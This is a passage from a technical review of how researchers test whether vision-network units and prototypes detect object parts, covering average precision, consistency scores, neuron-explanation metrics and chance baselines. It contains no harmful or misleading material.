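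The final score is average precision (AP), which combines coverage and exclusivity in one number. To calculate it, one ranks all the detections by activation and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the part's instances found so far. AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, with zero for levels the detector never reaches. Suppose the photographs contain four wheels, and the ranked detections are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first wheel, 2/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. The detector misses the fourth wheel, which contributes zero, so the AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 54 per cent.

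Choosing the best single unit in the last convolutional layer for each part gave a mean average precision of 19.0 per cent over the 105 parts. Without the regressor, it was 6.1 per cent, and the units could detect only large parts such as torsos.

### Searching for combinations of units

Different units may detect the same part from different viewpoints, such as wheels seen from the side or at an angle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also looked for the set of units whose pooled detections give the highest AP for a part. A layer of 256 units has too many possible sets to test them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random sets of about five units each. In each of 100 rounds, it favours the sets with the highest AP, recombines them, and switches some units in or out at random.

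The selected sets had 19 units on average and raised the mean average precision from 19.0 per cent with one unit to 24.2 per cent. Pooling all 256 units gave only 9.2 per cent, because the irrelevant ones added so many false detections. Pooling the same number of units as the search had selected, but choosing those that performed best individually, gave 18.8 per cent. This was slightly worse than using one unit, apparently because the best units for a part tend to respond to the same views of it.

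The results differ greatly between parts. The table gives the AP for some of them, in per cent:

| Part | Best unit in layer 1 | Best unit in layer 5 | Best set in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 |
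| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

### Thirty-four parts or seventy-one

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if the best set of units in the last convolutional layer had an AP above 30 per cent, a threshold they call generous. The network detected 34 of the 105 parts by this standard. When they instead counted every part for which the set found more than half of the instances, ignoring false detections, the number rose to 71.

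So for at least 37 parts, a set of units finds most of the instances but has an AP below 30 per cent. By the time each set has found half of the instances, its precision can be no higher than 60 per cent, because higher precision over the first half of the recall range would push the AP above 30 per cent. At least four in ten of its detections up to that point are therefore false. In the terms used earlier, these sets have coverage without exclusivity.

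The actual rate of false detections is probably higher still. The test for a cow's head used only crops of cows, so it excluded any responses the units had to horses, people or fences.

### What the help to the units means for the count

Nearly every choice in this experiment favoured finding parts. The photographs came from the network's training set. Cropping removed most of the background and put the parts at fairly stable positions, the regressor corrected the boxes, and the genetic search selected sets of units by the same score that determined which parts passed. Only a third of the parts passed despite these advantages, which is strong evidence against the idea that most parts have a detector in this network.

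It is less clear that the 34 parts that passed have detectors. The regressor can find a part even if the unit does not respond to it. Suppose a unit responds to a strip of road in the lower half of its receptive field. The centre of the field then often lies on a car's wheel, and the regressor only has to trim the box. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept this kind of offset. They think a unit that consistently fires at the same place relative to a part should be called a part detector. That is reasonable if the goal is to locate parts, but the unit in this example does not support the form claim, because it does not respond to the wheel's shape.

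The first-layer scores show how much the regressor can raise AP. Units in that layer cover only 11 by 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours, so none can recognise a torso. Yet with the regressor, the best one has an AP of 43.1 per cent for cow torsos and 48.7 for horse torsos. Without it, first-layer units score zero on both. The regressor enlarges their tiny boxes to the size of a torso, which works because a torso fills much of the crop. An edge detector can therefore exceed the 30 per cent threshold for torsos and bottle bodies, so passing it is weak evidence that a unit detects such parts. The evidence for heads is much stronger, as the AP for a person's head rises from 6.6 per cent in the first layer to 58.2 in the last.

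The regressor can also cause a unit to fail the test even though it detects a part. A weighted sum of eleven numbers predicts the box around a dog's tail poorly, because the tail may be long or short and point in any direction. Some of the 71 missing parts could have been detected by units whose boxes were predicted badly.

Larger parts scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object. Some of this correlation may come from the test itself, as the torsos suggest. However, bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads have an AP of around 60 per cent even though they take up only about a fifth of the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how much the class score depends on these parts, which they measured separately by blacking the parts out.

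### Other networks

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on five more networks. One of them was VGG16, a deeper convolutional network that classifies images more accurately than AlexNet. The scores are for the best sets of units in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classes, then PASCAL object detection | 24.2 |
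| AlexNet | ImageNet classes only | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | PASCAL object detection only | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | Scene classes (Places) | 18.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet classes, then PASCAL object detection | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet classes only | 22.1 |

An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet classification does almost as well as the main network, so the findings also apply to ordinary classifiers. The scene network does clearly worse, which fits the small number of part labels it received in Network Dissection. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that networks learn parts to the degree that the task requires them.

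They also suggest that better networks have better part detectors, but the evidence for this is mixed. VGG16 scores higher than AlexNet after training on object detection, but slightly lower with ImageNet training alone, even though it is the more accurate classifier.

### What people saw in the same units

PASCAL-Part has no label for many parts, so the detection test cannot be used to count all the units that respond to parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used human judges instead. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their main network, and each of the 16 object classes, a judge saw the ten crops of that class that activated the unit most. Shading covered each crop except where the unit was active, and a green square marked the peak.

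The judge then decided whether the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten images. If so, the judge classified it as a part, as background or as something else, and typed a name for it. Two experts shared the 4,096 questions. On one class that both judged, they chose the same type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

For the average object class, the judges found that 7 per cent of the units (18 of 256) responded to a part. Often, several of these units responded to the same part. Another 3 per cent responded to background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to other things. These other things were mostly colours and textures, but included fragments of parts (the area between a dog's eyes and nose), groups of parts (a bird's legs and beak) and the top of a train together with the sky. For 78 per cent of the units, the judges saw nothing consistent.

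The judges considered one object class at a time, so the last figure does not mean that 78 per cent of the units are meaningless. A unit that responds to cats' faces is unlikely to respond consistently to images of trains, and would count as inconsistent for that class. This may largely explain why human raters found a larger share of units interpretable (194 of 256) in Zhou and colleagues' study of a scene network, where the strongest patches could come from any image. Similarly, the 7 per cent is the share of units that respond to a part of a given class, so the share that respond to a part of at least one class must be higher.

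The judges found a matching unit for 59 of the 105 annotated parts, while 34 parts passed the detection test. Only 24 parts met both criteria. Of the ten that passed only the detection test, four were animal torsos, for which the judges preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back". Another four were views of a vehicle, such as the left side of a bus, which PASCAL-Part lists as parts. The last two were the stern of an aeroplane and the body of a bottle.

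The judges found a unit for each of the other 35 parts, but these parts failed the detection test. The judges' task was easier for a unit to pass because the unit had to be right on only seven of its ten best images. Misses and false alarms on other images did not count, and the unit's highlighted area did not have to match the part's outline. The 35 parts failed the detection test even though it allowed sets of units, while the judges looked only at single units.

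Cropping may have inflated the judges' count too, since it makes a wheel hard to tell from the bottom corner of the crop.

The judges also named nearly 30 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including bicycle hubs and spokes, car grilles and dogs' foreheads. A network can therefore score low on annotated parts because its detectors respond to different parts from those the dataset's makers chose to label, although these extra parts passed only the easier test.

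### Networks built to compare parts

None of the networks discussed so far was trained to look for parts. A prototype network must classify an image by comparing patches of it with a stored set of learned patches, so it should be more likely to respond to parts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents the original design, ProtoPNet, and tests it mainly on the bird species of CUB-200-2011.

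ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, whose output for a 224-by-224 image is a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. A prototype is one more vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them. For prototype $p_j$, the network measures the distance to the vector $z$ at every grid position and keeps the best match:

$$g_j = \max_z \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

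where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when some patch almost coincides with the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head had a similarity of 3.954, and a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow had 1.447. The class scores are weighted sums of these similarities.

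Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its vectors and prototypes together. The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong classes, a term that pulls patches of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and a term that pushes them away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces every prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of its species, so that the network can display a real patch for each prototype. The third stage adjusts the weights of the final sum.

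An explanation then takes the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a training bird". But training uses no part annotations. The two extra terms reward prototypes that are typical of a species, and a patch of colour that runs from the wing to the back could satisfy them as well as a wing could. Some prototypes fall on the background instead of the bird. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that ProtoPNet's developers had seen this and proposed a pruning step to remove such prototypes.

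### The consistency and stability scores

For several years, developers supported their claims about prototypes mostly with selected pictures. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with two scores based on the 15 kinds of part marked with points in CUB.

Both scores start in the same way. For each test image of a prototype's species, one enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the size of the image, draws a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the highest value, and lists the annotated points inside it. Let $a_{j,i}$ be the share of these images in which part $i$ is inside the box of prototype $j$. The prototype is consistent if one part is there at least 80 per cent of the time, and the consistency score is the share of all $M$ prototypes that are consistent:

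$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_{j,i} \ge 0.8\}.$$

If a species has 30 test images, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the beak in at least 24 of them.

The stability score is the share of images in which the box contains exactly the same set of parts before and after adding slight random noise to the image, averaged over all prototypes.

ProtoPNet scored only 15.1 to 31.6 per cent on consistency when built on five different convolutional networks, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not stay on one part. Its stability was between 53.8 and 60.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues' model reached a consistency of 56.5 to 72.0 per cent on the same five networks. One of its two additions keeps the deep maps spatially aligned with earlier layers, whose values depend on smaller regions of the image. The other lets a prototype contribute only to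 its own species.

A prototype can score highly without detecting a specific part. A box of 72 by 72 pixels covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224 image and can include the beak, eye and throat of a small bird, so a consistent prototype may at best detect the head region. A prototype that always lands on empty sky gets a perfect stability score, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise is added. Both scores also use the peak of the enlarged map to locate the evidence, although Schlinge and colleagues report criticism of this way of locating prototypes.

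Consistency also doesn't penalise repetition. If all ten prototypes of a species land on the head, the score is 100 per cent, even if none of them detects the wings or tail. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which three of the four most active prototypes cluster around the wing. The paper proposes a distinctiveness score, defined as one minus the average IoU between the boxes of prototypes of the same species. Because prototypes scattered over the background would also be distinct, it adds a comprehensiveness score for how thoroughly the prototypes cover the object.

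### Newer prototype models

More recent models do better, though not on every measure. *OPAL*, for example, gives each class its own fixed set of channels and makes all channels compete for each image position. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare it with two earlier models, PIP-Net and LucidPPN. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, present IsoPartFormer, a vision transformer that processes each part separately so that no evidence can enter it from elsewhere in the image. All scores are for CUB, in per cent:

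| Model | Consistency | Stability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, convolutional | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | Huang and colleagues |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 | Carretero and colleagues |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 | Carretero and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet, vision transformer | 2.5 | 54.6 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
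| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 63.0 | 79.3 | Tomczyk and colleagues |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 | Tomczyk and colleagues |

Stability has clearly improved, but consistency has not exceeded the 72.0 per cent that Huang and colleagues reported in 2022. Even in the best of these models, more than a quarter of the prototypes do not stay on one part. LucidPPN's 71.2 per cent may be partly due to its training. Carretero and colleagues point out that it learns from part masks generated by a separate part-discovery network.

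Comparisons between rows from different papers are unreliable. ProtoPNet's results range from 2.5 to 31.6 per cent depending on the underlying network, a larger difference than most of those between rival designs. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the lack of standardised evaluation as an open problem.

Classification accuracy is not a reliable substitute for these scores. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype models generally had higher consistency and stability. But when Carretero and colleagues removed from OPAL both the competition between channels and the step that keeps only each channel's highest value, its accuracy in classifying birds fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3.

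Building prototypes into a network may not make them more consistent. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) derives prototypes from a classifier that has already been trained. With three prototypes per class, the consistency of its prototypes on four convolutional networks was 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier prototype models.

All the scores in the table depend on one dataset of bird images in which a point marks each part. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both measures to FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds in which the exact position of every part is known. This removes annotation errors, but the birds are artificial. *FaCT* (2025) criticizes the use of human part masks more generally, because they exist for few classes and because a useful feature need not correspond to an annotated part. It instead uses DINOv2, a separate vision model, to measure how similar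 the regions that activate a feature are across images. This works for any class, but a high score does not identify the part, and a feature that always responds to the same kind of fur might also score well. The method also subtracts the score of a "random" feature, whose regions are placed by chance in every image. The consistency score has no such correction.

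## Scores and chance baselines for a match

Whether a label such as "wheel" passes a test depends on the choice of score as well as on the unit. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 crops in a probe dataset show wheels, and a unit fires on 50 crops, 45 of which show wheels. Exclusivity, the share of firings that are on wheels, is 45/50, or 0.90. Coverage, the share of wheel crops that the unit fires on, is 45/100, or 0.45. The IoU is 45 / (50 + 100 − 45), or 0.43.

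The same firings can also support other labels. Suppose "vehicle" applies to 300 crops, including all 50 on which the unit fires, and "spoked wheel" applies to only 15 crops, and the unit fires on every one of them. The last column gives the correlation between firing and the label, each counted as 1 or 0:

| Label | Crops with the label | Share of firings that show it | Share of its crops detected | IoU | Correlation |
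|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoked wheel | 15 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Wheel | 100 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Vehicle | 300 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

"Vehicle" has the highest share of firings, "spoked wheel" has the highest share of crops detected, and "wheel" has the highest IoU and correlation. Someone who looks only at a unit's top images is measuring the share of firings, so they will tend to choose a label that is too general. This is a serious problem for parts, because almost every photograph of a car's wheel also shows a car. "Car" therefore fits the top images of a wheel unit at least as well as "wheel" does.

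### Two sanity tests for a score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe a framework that covers all of these scores. It has three ingredients:

- The activation vector $a$ contains the unit's activation on each image of the probe dataset.
- The concept vector $c$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each image, which states how far the label applies. The numbers can come from a labelled dataset, from the share of human raters who see the concept, or from another model.
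- The score $s(a, c)$ measures how well the two vectors agree.

Nineteen published evaluation methods fit this framework. Network Dissection is one of them, with an entry for every pixel instead of every image. Some scores, such as the IoU, first need a threshold that turns activations into firing or not firing. Others use the activations as they are. Over $n$ images, for example, the correlation is

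$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a vector and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the label as a prediction of whether the unit will fire. Their "recall" is therefore the share of the unit's firings that occur on images showing the concept (0.90 for "wheel" above), and their "precision" is the share of the concept's images on which the unit fires. Many readers would call the first measure precision, because the two names swap when the unit is treated as a classifier of wheels.

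Two tests check whether a score distinguishes a correct label from a worse one. The missing-labels test makes the label too specific by deleting each positive entry of the concept vector with probability one half. The extra-labels test makes it too general by adding positive entries at random until there are about twice as many. Both changes should lower the score.

In the wheel example, the missing-labels test leaves about 50 wheel crops, and the unit fires on 22 or 23 of them. The share of wheels detected stays at 0.45 despite the missing labels, but the IoU falls from 0.43 to 0.29. The extra-labels test wrongly labels about 100 more crops as wheels. The share of firings on crops labeled as wheels rises from 0.90 to 0.91 because the unit fires on a few of the mislabeled crops, but the IoU falls from 0.43 to 0.22.

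Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on units from eight combinations of model and dataset, covering vision and language, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. They tried 18 scores. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the units in every test. The table gives the results on real units for eleven of the scores, in per cent of units:

| Score | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
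|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Agreement after subtracting the means | 99 | 100 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | Agreement without subtracting the means | 99 | 99 | yes |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 96 | 99 | yes |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two shares | 94 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | Overlap divided by union | 94 | 100 | yes |
| "Recall" | Share of firings that show the concept | 99 | 0 | no |
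| "Precision" | Share of the concept's images detected | 46 | 100 | no |
| Mean difference | Average activation with the concept minus without | 60 | 99 | no |
| AUC | Chance that a firing image has a higher concept value than a non-firing one | 95 | 59 | no |
| Accuracy | Share of images on which firing and label agree | 24 | 70 | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on the strongest images plus a random sample | 88 | 60 | no |

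Only five of the 18 scores clearly pass. Failures occur mostly with rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the images that show its concept, which make up a share $\gamma$ of the dataset. Labelling twice as many images with the concept makes a share $\gamma$ of the labels wrong, so accuracy falls from 1 to $1-\gamma$. If the concept appears in one image in 10,000, the drop is 0.0001, which is too small to notice. But the IoU falls from 1 to $\gamma/(2\gamma)$, or one half, however rare the concept is.

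Adding random labels is an artificial way of making a label too general, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the extra-labels test on the 1,000 class units of a vision transformer, replacing each class with the next wider category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The IoU and the correlation fell for over 99 per cent of the units, and the share of firings fell for none. The images that show a car include nearly all of those that show a car's wheel, so across whole images the label "car" is related to "wheel" much as a wider category would be, even though a wheel is not a kind of car.

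Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, mostly the class units of the last layer. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 both 0.81. IoU and F1 always tie because $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, which means they rank labels identically. The share of firings reached only 0.67, but the share of images detected reached 0.80, almost the same as IoU, even though it fails the missing-labels test. The gap between passing and failing scores is therefore not always large. They also caution that class units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

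Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a constant added to a unit's activations. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute units lowered the cosine result on this comparison from 0.90 to 0.04, because activations that are high everywhere resemble a label that applies everywhere. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so it does not change what a unit detects. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the mean, which removes the constant.

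Some methods test a unit on generated images. To test a unit for wheels, for example, they count generated pictures of wheels as positive and ordinary photographs as negative. Many street photographs also contain wheels, so the concept vector is missing labels. The usual remedy is to choose a score that missing labels do not affect, but such a score also cannot show that the label given to the unit is too specific.

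### The cost of labelling every image

Studies with human raters have mostly used a unit's top images because rating them is cheap. Computing a correlation requires ratings for every image in the probe dataset, including the vast majority that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this costs about $600 for one unit and one label, with three raters per image. Rating a small random sample is not enough, because it may contain no examples of the concept.

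They instead sample the images that affect the correlation most. A cheap vision-language model first estimates the concept vector. With both vectors scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, image $i$ enters the sample with a probability proportional to

$$|\,\bar{a}_i \, \bar{c}_i^{\text{est}} + 0.001\,|.$$

Importance sampling favours images on which the unit responds strongly and the concept seems to be present. It then weights each sampled image to compensate for how likely it was to be chosen, so the estimate is not biased towards the top images. Correlation computed on a mix of top and random images fails because it lacks this correction. Importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same error.

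Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with five units, they gave the wrong answer 13 per cent of the time. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, 1,000 images would yield about 130 false positives and, at best, one true positive. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with the known error rate and the vision-language model's estimate. This cut the number of ratings by another factor of about five. Together, the two steps reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Labels made of several weighted concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", scored best overall on the two vision models they examined, ahead of labels written by language models.

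### Random labels and untrained networks

Even a sound score is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, the score that a random, untrained or deliberately mismatched detector obtains on the same test. The simplest baseline uses a random label. *CoSy* (2024) compares true and random labels for 50 class units and finds high scores for the true labels and low scores for the random ones. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) makes the same comparison for IoU and AUC. This test is very easy to pass, because almost any score will be higher for "wheel" than for "tennis court" when the unit detects wheels. The two scores in *CoSy*, a form of AUC and the mean difference, pass it but fail the missing-labels test.

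An untrained network is a more demanding baseline, because it has the same architecture and receives the same images. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, about 250 of 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces. At their significance threshold of one in 1,000, chance alone would produce at most about 43 such units. The units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures and responded to scrambled faces no more than to other objects.

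This preference is much weaker than "face detector" normally implies. Baek and colleagues counted every position of every activation map as a separate unit, and the objects in their pictures were matched in size and location. A unit could therefore prefer faces at one spot without responding to them elsewhere. Their test also required only that faces tend to produce higher activations than other pictures, so a unit could pass it and still respond to many other objects. Still, the result means that a significant preference for a part is not enough to show that the network learned to detect it.

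Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection's stricter match to snapshots of an AlexNet during training on scenes. Part and object detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. Two units matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane", which suggests that a unit can respond to an object's context before it detects the object.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched latents to annotated bird attributes and to objects in everyday scenes. The F1 of the matches dropped clearly when they replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations, but a popular measure of similarity among the images that most strongly activate a latent barely changed. They subtract the untrained autoencoder's score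 from the trained one's, partly because a larger dictionary finds more matches by chance. Their baseline leaves the underlying vision model trained, so it isolates what the autoencoder adds and does not test what the vision model has learned.

In some tests, randomized models score nearly as well as trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions of the latents or their activation patterns at random values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for transformers with random weights. A high score for how well labels describe latents can therefore come from the data or the architecture.

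### Regions learned from a classifier's decisions

For parts, one can also keep the trained network and mismatch the part masks. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, do this in two ways. Their method does not label existing units. It learns a set of image regions from which one can predict a vision transformer's decision about one class, such as "school bus". It uses no part annotations, and the classifier's weights stay fixed. The procedure is as follows:

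1. Shift the image by multiples of 4 pixels to make 16 views, and run each through the classifier as far as the last layer. Interleaving the 16 grids of 14 by 14 patch vectors gives a grid of 56 by 56. These are the vectors that the class token can draw on in the last layer.
2. Compare each vector with 20 learned prototypes and assign its position to the most similar one. This divides the image into regions that do not overlap. The prototypes are the same for every image.
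3. Give the maps of ten of these regions to a small convolutional network, which predicts whether the classifier will choose the class. The other ten regions absorb the rest of the image and have no influence on the prediction.
4. Adjust the prototypes and the small network to reduce the prediction errors and a total-variation penalty, which favours small regions with short boundaries.
5. Freeze the prototypes and replace the small network with a scorecard.

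Each of the ten maps has a learned sign, and the small network can only raise its prediction when a positive region grows. The main version of the scorecard uses only the positive regions. If region $k$ covers a share $a_k$ of the image, the scorecard predicts the class when

$$\sum_k p_k \, \mathbb{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T,$$

where $m_k$ is the area the region needs, $p_k$ is a whole number of points and $T$ is the required total. One scorecard for school buses requires 5 points. A photograph of a bus earns 14, and an ambulance earns 2, for its wheels.

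Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards agreed with the classifier 98.4 per cent of the time, with images inside and outside the class weighted equally. However, most of the images outside the class were easy to reject. When the classifier rejected images from the five most similar classes, the scorecards rejected only 62 per cent of them.

Tredowicz and colleagues state that this agreement, which they call fidelity, does not show that they have recovered the classifier's causal mechanism. In a direct test, they replaced the pixels of positive regions for beagles and school buses, and the small network followed only 2 to 4 per cent of the resulting changes in the classifier's decision. The regions predict the classifier's answer well on ordinary photographs, but the classifier may compute it in another way.

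### Shifted masks and masks from another image

Tredowicz and colleagues compared the regions with the part masks of PartImageNet++ on 100 photographs each of beagles and school buses. Their main measure is normalised mutual information (NMI), which states how much knowing a pixel's region reveals about its part. It starts from

$$I = \sum_{r,q} \pi(r,q) \log \frac{\pi(r,q)}{\pi(r)\,\pi(q)},$$

where $\pi(r,q)$ is the share of the annotated part pixels that lie in region $r$ and part $q$. Normalising puts the result between 0, if regions and parts are unrelated, and 1, if each determines the other.

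They calculated two chance baselines. One moves each part mask by a random distance, with whatever leaves the image on one side re-entering on the other. The other pairs the regions of one image with the part masks of another image of the same class. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Class | NMI | Shifted masks | Masks from another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
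| School bus | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The regions agree with the parts 12 to 17 times as well as with the shifted masks, and position in the picture cannot explain this agreement. Photographers tend to place a dog's head in the upper half of the picture, so a region that always covered the upper half would overlap with heads without responding to them. It would also beat the shifted-mask baseline, because shifting moves the masks away from where heads usually are. Masks from another beagle photograph keep the head in its usual place, so a region that only tracks position should agree with them about as well as with the correct masks. However, the regions agree with these masks as poorly as with the shifted ones.

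Position can matter a great deal in other measurements. On a separate set of photographs of the two classes, Tredowicz and colleagues measured how much of the positive regions' area lies inside ImageNet's boxes around whole objects. For beagles it was 95.0 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for a disc of the same area in the centre of the image. For school buses, the regions were clearly better than the disc, at 94.7 per cent against 81.6.

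Masks from another image do not control for position within the object. A method that cut every bus into an upper and a lower half could beat both baselines, because its regions would move with the bus. Tredowicz and colleagues found that a region's identity explained 29 per cent of the variance in its position within the object's frame for school buses and 9 per cent for beagles, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The beagle regions are therefore not just fixed slices of the dog. They could still correspond to its coloured patches, because neither baseline separates a part's shape from its colour or texture.

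The ratio to chance also depends on the number of images tested. About four fifths of the photographs were used to fit the regions. On the remaining 22 beagle and 25 school-bus photographs, the NMI was 0.105 for both classes, close to the overall result. But the shifted-mask baseline rose to 0.018 and 0.020, which lowered the ratio to between 5 and 6. The baseline was higher because chance matches average out less over fewer images.

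The number of regions matters too. Tredowicz and colleagues ran the same test on PDiscoFormer, a vision transformer that its developers trained to divide objects into parts while classifying them. The table gives the results for school buses. Precision is the share of the regions' area that lies in any annotated part, and for *AtomEx* it covers only the positive regions:

| Model | Labels, including background | NMI | Shifted masks | Precision |
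|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AtomEx* | 20 | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.95 |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts | 9 | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.92 |
| PDiscoFormer, 25 parts | 26 | 0.171 | 0.015 | 0.88 |
| PDiscoFormer, 50 parts | 51 | 0.170 | 0.011 | 0.82 |

Increasing the number of parts from 8 to 25 nearly doubles PDiscoFormer's NMI, but the baseline rises almost as much. The model with 25 parts also covers the houses behind the bus. This lowers its precision but doesn't affect its NMI, which counts only pixels inside annotated parts.

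### What the regions leave unmatched

An NMI of about 0.1 is far above chance but far from 1. It falls short of 1 partly because the regions and the annotations divide the object differently. In one training run, three of the five positive beagle regions had 85 to 92 per cent of their area in the head. PartImageNet++ has a single label for the head, so the label does not determine which of the three regions a pixel is in. A fourth region lay mostly in the body, and the fifth was split between the body and the paws. No region had the tail as its main part.

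The school-bus regions fit the annotations less well. Regions that people would call windows, roof lights and yellow panels fell mostly within two large annotated parts, the driver's cabin and the students' cabin. Only 49 per cent of the wheel region's area was on wheels. The positive regions covered only 1 per cent of the annotated stop signs.

One of the six regions on the school-bus scorecard covers the road under the bus, and 98 per cent of its area lies outside every annotated part. PartImageNet++ has no label for road, and NMI leaves out pixels without a part label, so this region hardly affects NMI. NMI can therefore be good even when the scorecard includes points for context.

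The division into regions is also only partly reproducible. Across the three training runs, the positive areas for school buses overlapped with an average IoU of 0.75, and the regions within them were nearly the same. For beagles the IoU was 0.55, compared with 0.16 by chance. The muzzle region of one run had no counterpart in another, and a positive region in one run included specks of grass.

A region that fits a part well on one class may not detect that part in general. The region that Tredowicz and colleagues call "top of the head" covers 5.2 per cent of one beagle photograph but only 0.03 per cent of a photograph of a black dog, so it probably misses most of the black dog's head. The "ears" region covers 4.7 per cent of the beagle photograph and 10.8 per cent of the black dog photograph, so it may respond to dark fur as much as to ears.

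## Separating a part's shape from its texture and colour

A unit can match the wheels in every photograph but respond to their dark colour or tyre tread rather than their shape. To tell which of these properties, called cues, a unit responds to, researchers need images in which one cue changes while the others stay the same. They first tested whole classifiers to find out which cues the class decision depends on, and they still disagree about the answer.

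### Cue conflict

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. In the first, a network combines edges into shapes such as wheels and windows, then combines these into a car. In the second, local surface patterns matter more than shape. BagNets, convolutional networks designed with small receptive fields, gave the texture account some support. A BagNet that sees at most 9 by 9 pixels at a time had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network.

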